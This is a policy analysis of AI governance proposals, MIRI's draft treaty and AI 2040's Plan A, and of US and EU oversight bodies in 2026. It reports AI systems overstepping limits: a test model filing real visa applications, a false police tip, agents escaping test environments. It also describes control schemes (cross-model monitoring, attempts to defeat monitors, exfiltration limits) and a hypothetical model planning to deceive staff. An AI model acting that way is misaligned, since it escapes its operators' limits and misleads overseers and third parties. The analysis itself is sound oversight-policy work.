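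Those figures depend on the example's assumptions, but even the longest is far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. Their treaty lets the council limit chip production, which would lengthen Gan's timeline. But the council would have to agree on the limit, so the country with more to gain from new chips could refuse.

The treaty also assumes that existing models cannot do much to help build superintelligence. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring use harder and more invasive. The assumption about existing models looks weaker after METR's November 2026 review of automated research at Anthropic.

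### Would the United States and China agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, but they argue that political will can appear quickly after a crisis or a near miss, so a treaty should be ready. They would begin with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large training runs and jointly testing verification methods. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI admits that its staff are not policy experts and may have made "foolish mistakes".

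In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Three days later, lawmakers introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Neither proposal shows that Congress or the president would accept the far stricter limits in MIRI's treaty.

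*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. The treaty partly addresses this by giving China an equal veto and ending the American race to stay ahead. But the United States would keep its better existing models, much as Baruch's plan would have left it with bombs and the knowledge of how to build them. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would not make Chinese leaders trust the deal.

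Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, compares it to a defensive alliance and points out that former enemies have joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits only if both governments see superintelligence mainly as a shared threat rather than as a weapon the other might get first.

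Some people who accept the danger may still object to the power the treaty would give governments, which would track chips and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because the people who built a superintelligence that obeyed them, possibly fewer than ten, could gain unrivalled power. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting decades of surveillance, under rules that two governments control, to prevent something that might not have happened.

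## Two national regulators and a shared capability ceiling: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents a policy called Plan A through a year-by-year story in the style of AI 2027. Plan A is less drastic than MIRI's treaty and would let the United States and China keep developing AI, but more slowly. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and the two governments would share a capability ceiling and raise it at the same time.

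Unlike AI 2027, AI 2040 is a recommendation. In the story, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. According to 80,000 Hours' late July interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted it, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

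Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors chose to have the American government make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests. The story therefore cannot show that Washington would choose this plan, but it does show in detail what the plan would require.

### The deal and the first pause

In the story, a new American president proposes the deal to China in 2029, after several alarming advances in AI. China accepts partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie with the United States would improve its position.

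All new training then stops for about six months. Companies keep serving customers while technicians refit the existing data centres so they can run models but not train them. Meanwhile, the companies build new training centres with built-in monitoring equipment. Training resumes when the monitoring system is ready. As with the gain-of-function pauses, nobody has to show that a particular model is safe before work restarts. However, it is easier for both sides to confirm that equipment works than that a policy is finished.

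Over the next year or two, most other countries with large AI programmes or a role in chipmaking join a group called the Consortium. Alexander describes these members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Kokotajlo admits that the authors did not work out how much power each country would have.

### Growth under the ceiling

From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable models in the monitored data centres. Most of the improvement comes from extra compute. AI 2040 expects larger versions of familiar designs to bring fewer surprises than new designs would. Governments can also destroy a data centre, but they cannot make people forget an algorithm.

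| Step | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training in 2029, then restart | The two governments | Whether the monitoring system works |
| Approve a model under the ceiling | The company's own national regulator | A safety case and public training records |
| Raise the ceiling | The United States and China together | Safety cases, and criticism from rivals and outside researchers |
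| Stop at expert level in the mid-2030s | The Consortium | Whether people could control anything more capable |
| Resume around 2040 | The Consortium's governments | Whether researchers have solved alignment |

The plan has no voting rule for the joint decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, quotes the story's main example of a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while in use. Continual learning would undermine safety cases, because they depend on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

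The critic objected that agreements normally exist to replace this sort of bargaining, and asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome something better, but that letting countries see each other's research would already be an improvement. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign a deal with so little structure. That seems right, since they would be making their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how disputes would end.

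The lack of a procedure also makes it unclear what happens by default when the two countries disagree. If they must raise the ceiling together, it stays where it is. But each country approves its own companies' methods, so a disputed method remains legal in any country whose regulator allows it, and the worried country has to put pressure on the other. In MIRI's treaty, by contrast, either government could block a new training method by refusing to add it to the approved list.

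### The pause at expert level

In the mid-2030s, the Consortium stops raising the capability ceiling when it allows models about as good as the top human experts in almost every profession. Kokotajlo hopes such models would be weak enough to control but capable enough to transform the economy.

The safety case for this stage assumes some of the models may be misaligned. Models from other companies monitor everything each model does, and people and specially trained AIs keep trying to defeat the monitoring. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

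The pause limits how capable each model can be, but companies can still run more copies. Economic output roughly doubles each year, and governments restrict the supply of chips and robots to stop it growing faster. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a government dividend. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz considers the growth forecasts optimistic but agrees with another commentator that slower growth would not much change the recommendations.

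Researchers first use the pause to make the models reliably honest in ordinary conditions. They then have huge numbers of these models develop alignment methods that would also hold for superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest expert-level AIs, working at a hundred times human speed, plausibly could in a few years.

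Around 2040 the governments decide that the alignment problem is solved. They give aligned AIs control over things like nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders continue to make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after in the story, but Alexander says the quick timing is only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

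AI 2040 describes the knowledge that would justify resuming development, but not a test that would show when researchers had it. Much of the evidence would also come from AIs that might not be trustworthy. Publishing the research and having rival companies' models check it would help. Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before this point, because officials would approve models that only seemed aligned, and the honest AI workforce would never exist.

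### How each side would check the other

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed buyers and would send inspectors to monitor them. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of the chips already sold, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have records of their customers. The traced chips would then go to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors could enter.

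Operators of the training centres would publish records of their activity in real time, including the design of each model and the alignment methods used. The finished models would stay secret so that criminals could not remove their safeguards. Kokotajlo insisted on this openness because a company that expected monthly audits could break the rules between them, and a small number of auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless research. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

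Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Before the technology is ready, governments could send people to confirm that the chips were switched off, but then nobody could use the chips.

The checks could also expose a great deal of private activity. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan guarantees unrecorded AI use on computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

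The remaining 1.5 percent is untraced, and AI 2040 models a secret Chinese project that runs on smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan who cites the team's modelling writes that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The commenter estimates a chance of around 10 percent that the project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about 50 percent that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by then. On these figures, the plan is much more likely to fail because governments abandon it than because one of them cheats successfully.

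Kokotajlo adds that anyone who fears a small secret project should fear having no deal even more. If 1.5 percent of the chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, companies using the rest could get there in months. This is a sound reason to prefer the plan to a race, but it does not make the secret project less dangerous.

### Disabling new computing power

If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In case someone defeated the codes, the United States would also put its new centres somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own somewhere like Canada. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks,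 Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a similar deterrent against any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI.

The threat matters because compute keeps growing during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, calculates how much this would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make the explosion about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 (5²) times as fast in 2033 and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

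Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start an exchange that would ruin both. Here the same reluctance would protect the country that broke the deal, since punishing it would mean the other side losing its own data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would have an extra reason to hesitate because each country keeps roughly its pre-deal supply of chips in safe storage, so mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth.

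Kokotajlo wants the threat to be expensive to carry out, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute. He accepts that governments might not act if they thought a violation was probably safe, but argues that the world would still have gained several years of slower progress and better research. If Davidson's figures are right, however, the delay would also have made the final race far more dangerous. It is worth that risk only if alignment research advances enough in the meantime.

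Davidson would instead start by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it hard to destroy valuable ones. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because new algorithms are more likely to break existing safety methods, and because the safest designs may need much more compute.

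### Why the pause cannot last for ever

Alexander's main reason for limiting the slowdown is that agreements between rivals tend to fail. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the last one, New START, expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years.

The team estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal will fail within ten years, which is equivalent to a risk of about 6.7 percent each year. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the deal would have an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years. The yearly risk might decline, because Kokotajlo expects countries to have more to lose from a breakdown as their economies grow.

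Hidden chips also limit how long a pause can safely last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a much longer pause would give it time to succeed. Technology also gets cheaper, and once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, too many people could hide such a computer for inspections to work. Preventing this might require much harsher controls on research and the economy.

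Alexander adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war and pandemics, so a long enough delay could eventually reduce safety overall. He wants the work finished within a decade or two because of the risk of collapse. He thinks cheaper technology sets a limit of a few decades, and that the other dangers would allow slightly longer, though not centuries.

However, Kokotajlo also says governments could keep extending the pause if alignment remained unsolved. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict if the research takes thirty years. Governments would then have to choose between an increasingly fragile pause and a system they did not know how to control. Kokotajlo says he might support a complete shutdown instead if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades.

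### Can capability stay at a chosen level?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thinks the expert-level pause could not hold, because millions of brilliant AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years and people would lose control of the AIs regardless of the regulations. The plan's defender replied that any work on legal chips would have to be done in full view, and that anyone turning to illegal chips would have too few.

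That addresses the worry about a secret project better than the worry about how many models are running. Each model may be no better than a top expert, but a billion of them working at a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 100 billion people. Governments would rely on the monitoring to stop the models from using any of that effort for their own purposes.

It may also be hard to tell when models have reached the chosen level. A model could be far better than any human at mathematics and still be worse than an expert at managing a company. Regulators would have to decide whether to stop at the first superhuman skill, which would give up many of the benefits, or wait until the model matched experts at everything, by which time some of its abilities could be dangerous. In the story, the models that the Consortium releases to the public are supposed to be bad at AI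 research, so the plan at least includes a separate limit on the most dangerous skills.

The ceiling restricts which algorithms companies use. According to Davidson, companies may still research new methods as long as they publish them, and the Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal would already know the banned methods and could adopt them all at once.

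### When leaders explain the evidence away

Monitoring can show that a company is training a dangerous model, but officials still have to recognise the danger and act on it. A regulator may trust the companies too much, and a president who wants faster growth may accept a weak safety case. Kokotajlo calls regulators' mistakes his "number one concern" and thinks they are most likely in the first years of the deal, when officials have the least experience.

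He describes a case where the deal has worked for several years and a new American president strongly favours AI. Researchers have made real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries doubt this but aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy over it, so the United States goes ahead. The safety case may still be wrong, even though everyone has seen the evidence.

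AI 2040 relies mainly on publicity for protection. A company's rivals would have a reason to find faults in its safety case, so regulators would hear more than one side. This is an advantage over the committee in AI 2027, which heard only from people inside OpenBrain. Publicity works less well when all the companies want to proceed, or when the evidence is ambiguous enough for a leader to choose the convenient interpretation.

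Governments could agree in advance which findings would stop work, as the monitoring board of a clinical trial does. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because AI developers have already passed many points that people once considered obvious red lines. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically after a violation. This would prevent leaders from making excuses, but they would also be unable to stop the destruction if the alarm were false.

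The AI Futures Project has some evidence from about 100 tabletop exercises. In roughly ten of them, the United States and China were already interested in Plan A at the start, and these games went much better on average. About two of these ended in an AI takeover after the players limited compute without monitoring how companies used it. Alignment research made little progress, and a new administration then removed the limits. The games support the case for monitoring, but there were few of them, and they left out one of the hardest steps, which is getting both countries to want a deal.

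### Would both countries want it?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Those terms would give China American research and time to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its advantage in compute, and that China probably already gets much of the algorithmic research through leaks and spying. Negotiators could adjust the balance from there.

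China may also believe it does not need a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* cites its lead in electricity, robots and many kinds of manufacturing, and argues that an American lead of perhaps eight months in AI would probably not persuade Beijing to accept such intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want the plan while they think waiting helps them. He expects them to reconsider if they start to fear losing control of AI or realise they are not catching up.

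The researcher Richard Ngo criticised the plan for starting from competition with China when many Americans already want stricter rules at home. Kokotajlo has changed his mind since publication and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. That order would give China more reason to take the request seriously, and the safety benefits would not have to wait for a treaty.

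He tentatively suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that the requirement would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent, and he thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American ideas. If he is right, an American slowdown would reduce the country's lead by less than the usual argument against a unilateral pause assumes.

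Kokotajlo would also like a law that lets the US government stop an intelligence explosion without leaving the decision to the president alone. He suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions, but has not worked out how.

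## Bodies that exist in late 2026: the US Super Intelligence Force and the European AI Office

In late 2026 the United States has a voluntary review of new models, a safety pledge signed by six companies, and a White House task force that has until February to recommend what the government should do. It has no law like the one Kokotajlo wants. The European Union's AI Act lets officials make a company withdraw a model from the European market. Neither system gives a public body clear power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

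### The voluntary review of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required several agencies to design a review within 60 days. The agencies would build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

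A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides may choose together. The partners use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before criminals get a similar tool.

The government cannot use this review to block a release. A company can decline to take part, or release its model even after a worrying result. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Because the test measures only cyber skills, a misaligned model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for the review.

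Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would reduce America's lead over China. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that it was not overseeing all new models, which it called "government overreach". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA director had too much discretion and could use it against a company in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. The designation imposes no duty on a company, which limits the possible abuse. However, outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism because the White House decided not to publish the finished framework, as *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August.

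*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the order as part of a turn towards caution, along with a national security memorandum of 6 June that requires more testing of the AI the government itself uses. The memorandum also lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy. This gives the government more power over AI companies, but it could use that power to punish a company for restricting its own model, the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

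Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two newest models offline. The order's promise not to require licences did not prevent this, because it applies only to the order's section on frontier models and leaves other laws unchanged. So although the review is voluntary for companies, the government that runs it has already shown it can take models offline without it.

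### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects Trump's order the same day that agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In government documents the new term also covers ordinary AI, so it does not mean a system far beyond human ability.

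Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) names six signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) lists the same six companies. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists X instead of xAI, and other reports write "SpaceXAI". All three names refer to Musk's business, since xAI bought X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*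 (2026).

The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

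The accord covers more of the development process than the June order because it includes training and alignment. If a company follows it, people outside the development team will examine a model before release. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the accord gives the government no right to see them.

An AI company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty for breaking its promise, whereas a drug company that ignored a trial's monitoring board would have to answer to regulators. Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

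Zuckerberg was the accord's main drafter, and Huang helped win support for it, so the companies largely wrote their own terms. Zuckerberg and Amodei described it as a start. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law, and the companies agreed to keep meeting to set standards.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that the force had no statutory authority and no budget.

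The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes the job as assessing the risks and opportunities and recommending what the federal government should do. This makes the force an advisory committee. If its leaders disagree, Trump or Wiles presumably decides, and AI companies carry on in the meantime.

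At the meeting the leaders commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability", which should include misalignment. The others are cybersecurity, including critical infrastructure, and biosecurity, including research with both civilian and military uses. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the accord, and that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

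Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. An incident at Anthropic made this urgent. A model the company was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

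On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out the guidance's main definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, the event belongs in a different category. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

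Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the cause, and strengthen the controls before the system resumes work. This is close to a procedure for an emergency halt with a condition for restarting, but the company decides whether to stop the system and whether it has met the condition.

Prompt reporting also depends on noticing the problem. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay of more than two months by at most a week or two.

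Hoefer also points out that a candid report describes what failed and when the engineers knew, which is what a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want. The force may have tried to address this in mid-November. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Ketan, 2026), a news item on the site of the software company Emergent, reports that the force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that disclose incidents, for at least 12 months. If that is right, the force moved from threats to incentives within a month. Such protection might bring in more reports, as it has in aviation, but it would also weaken one of the few penalties a careless company faces. The force can recommend these limits, but each agency decides what to do about its own rules, and an agency's promise not to act would not stop private lawsuits.

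### Powers that the leaders hold separately

The force cannot stop a project, but some of its leaders run agencies that can put pressure on one. Ferguson runs the FTC, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices and has occasionally made companies destroy software. In 2021 a settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

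An order like that against a frontier model would be far more drastic than a pause. It would also take a long time to obtain if the company resisted, because the FTC would have to prove deception or a likely injury to consumers. The FTC could argue that a company had lied about its safety measures, but it would have more trouble with an unreleased model whose developer had told the truth.

Ferguson has already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. This may produce evidence that the voluntary system would not. But it also means that one of the officials asking companies to report incidents is investigating two of them, which might make AI companies' lawyers more wary of reporting. Investigating METR might also make outside evaluators more reluctant to get involved in an incident.

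### A Pentagon committee and a bill for compulsory testing

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is the body whose name sounds most like the committee in AI 2027. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* covered the proposal when it was part of the annual defence bill, which became law in December 2025. The law required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs and other senior military and civilian officials as members.

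The committee studies how AI might develop, including towards AGI, and how the department should adopt and control it. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and is due to close at the end of that year. It has no authority over private companies. It could recommend that the Pentagon refuse to use an unsafe system. The developer would then lose a customer but could keep training.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile groups. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces). A company that deployed a model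 without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would bar a company from deploying a model if it had not cooperated with the tests, but does not say that the model must pass them. A company could release a model despite an alarming result, unless another law stopped it. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so internal use could begin before any test. The senators treat the programme partly as a way to gather evidence. Within about a year, the energy secretary would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, after considering options that include nationalising projects that seem likely to produce superintelligence.

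Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although the senators could reintroduce it.

### An industry regulator under government supervision

The industry could regulate itself under government supervision, an option between voluntary promises and a federal licence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the Super Intelligence Force to encourage the six signatories to set up a self-regulatory body. This body would write safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents. The force would check whether these suited national security and the public interest, and whether the government needed new powers to enforce them.

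Nguyen's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Clayton supervised it when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The model is attractive for AI because the companies know the technology best and could update their standards faster than Congress could amend a law. Nguyen also wants to avoid rules heavy enough to hold back American companies or protect the largest ones from competition.

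Nguyen largely accepts the objection that the companies would be judging themselves. He argues that nobody will trust the six if they define safety, choose the measurements and decide who passes. He expects that, if left alone, they would measure only whether AI can develop itself, whether people can control it, and what it can do in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. He would bring in a national laboratory or a similar research centre to represent security agencies, and a technology policy group to represent civil society. Hospitals, banks and other users of frontier AI would also be members. If the body rejected their advice, they could complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would have a forum too.

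These additions would make it harder for the six to hide a disagreement, but they would not give the body power to stop one of its members. FINRA has that power because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and lets FINRA fine them or ban them from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body could keep training models.

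FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm has much influence. With only six companies, each is a large part of the industry, and each would have a motive to find fault with rivals' models and another to keep the standard low enough for its own. It is hard to predict which motive would be stronger. Such a body could probably write good incident procedures, because the companies' interests mostly align there. It would be poorly suited to deciding on a pause unless Congress made membership compulsory and gave the government the final decision.

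### What the European AI Office can order

The EU's AI Act is already binding law. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and has stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

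The European AI Office supervises these developers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so officials make the decisions rather than an independent board. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts and a board with a representative of each member country assist them, but neither can veto a decision.

A case could go through these steps:

1. The scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU and sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The office can also start a case without one.
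2. The Commission requires documents and information from the developer.
3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so, after consulting the member countries' board. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

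The act lets the Commission "request" these measures and fine a developer that refuses. The fine can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose the same fine on a developer that refuses to give it access to a model for an evaluation.

This gives the AI Office better access than any American body has. The scientific panel's members do not work inside the companies, so the panel depends more on what others tell it and would have trouble raising an alert about a model it had never heard of.

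By default, a model stays on the market while officials investigate. The burden of proof is mainly on the officials, who need a substantiated concern before they can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk. The act sets no deadline for completing the steps. In a "structured dialogue", the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is one way for a restriction to end, but the act contains no general test for letting a withdrawn model return. The procedure seems likely to be slower than the Commerce Department's June order.

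### When enforcement began, and where it stops

Developers' duties under the act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. It would leave the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged and extend the AI Office's role to many applications that a developer builds on its own model.

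The Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model since August. Four months is a short time for a procedure with this many steps, so the lack of an order is weak evidence of whether officials would be willing to use the power.

The power to order a withdrawal or recall covers only the European market. An American company could obey a withdrawal order and keep selling the model at home, though losing European revenue might discourage it from doing so. A recall would also achieve little for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies people have made.

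The AI Office has no clear power to stop a training run, because the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Developers still have to tell the Commission about a large model within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training ends. The Commission's guidelines also treat the duties to manage risk as covering a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run.

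The act is unclear about internal deployment. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot. The Commission could argue that the model is essential to a product, and the company could reply that it is a research tool that nobody outside the company can use. The Commission would have a weaker case if all the staff using the model were in California.

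OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies promised to go further in 2025, when they signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the act. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including loss of control, to be acceptable. This judgment, made by the developer itself, is the closest the European system comes to a checkpoint during development. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the act.

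The EU also ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in May 2026. The treaty requires its parties to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban because they conflict with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself, and the treaty creates no body that could impose a moratorium or ban.

### A suspicious model under both systems

Suppose a company in California has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, is using it for AI research, and plans to release it in the United States and Europe in six months. Probes of the model's internal activity start to pick up thoughts about deceiving the staff, as they did with Agent-4 in AI 2027, but the model has not yet done anything wrong.

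No federal law requires the company to tell anyone. The suspicion is not a control incident, because the model has taken no action, and it may not even be a near-miss. If the company follows the accord, its internal checkers, outside auditor and board committee should hear about it. The company could also disclose it voluntarily, as OpenAI has done with other cases. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents when it published its own reporting framework in September.

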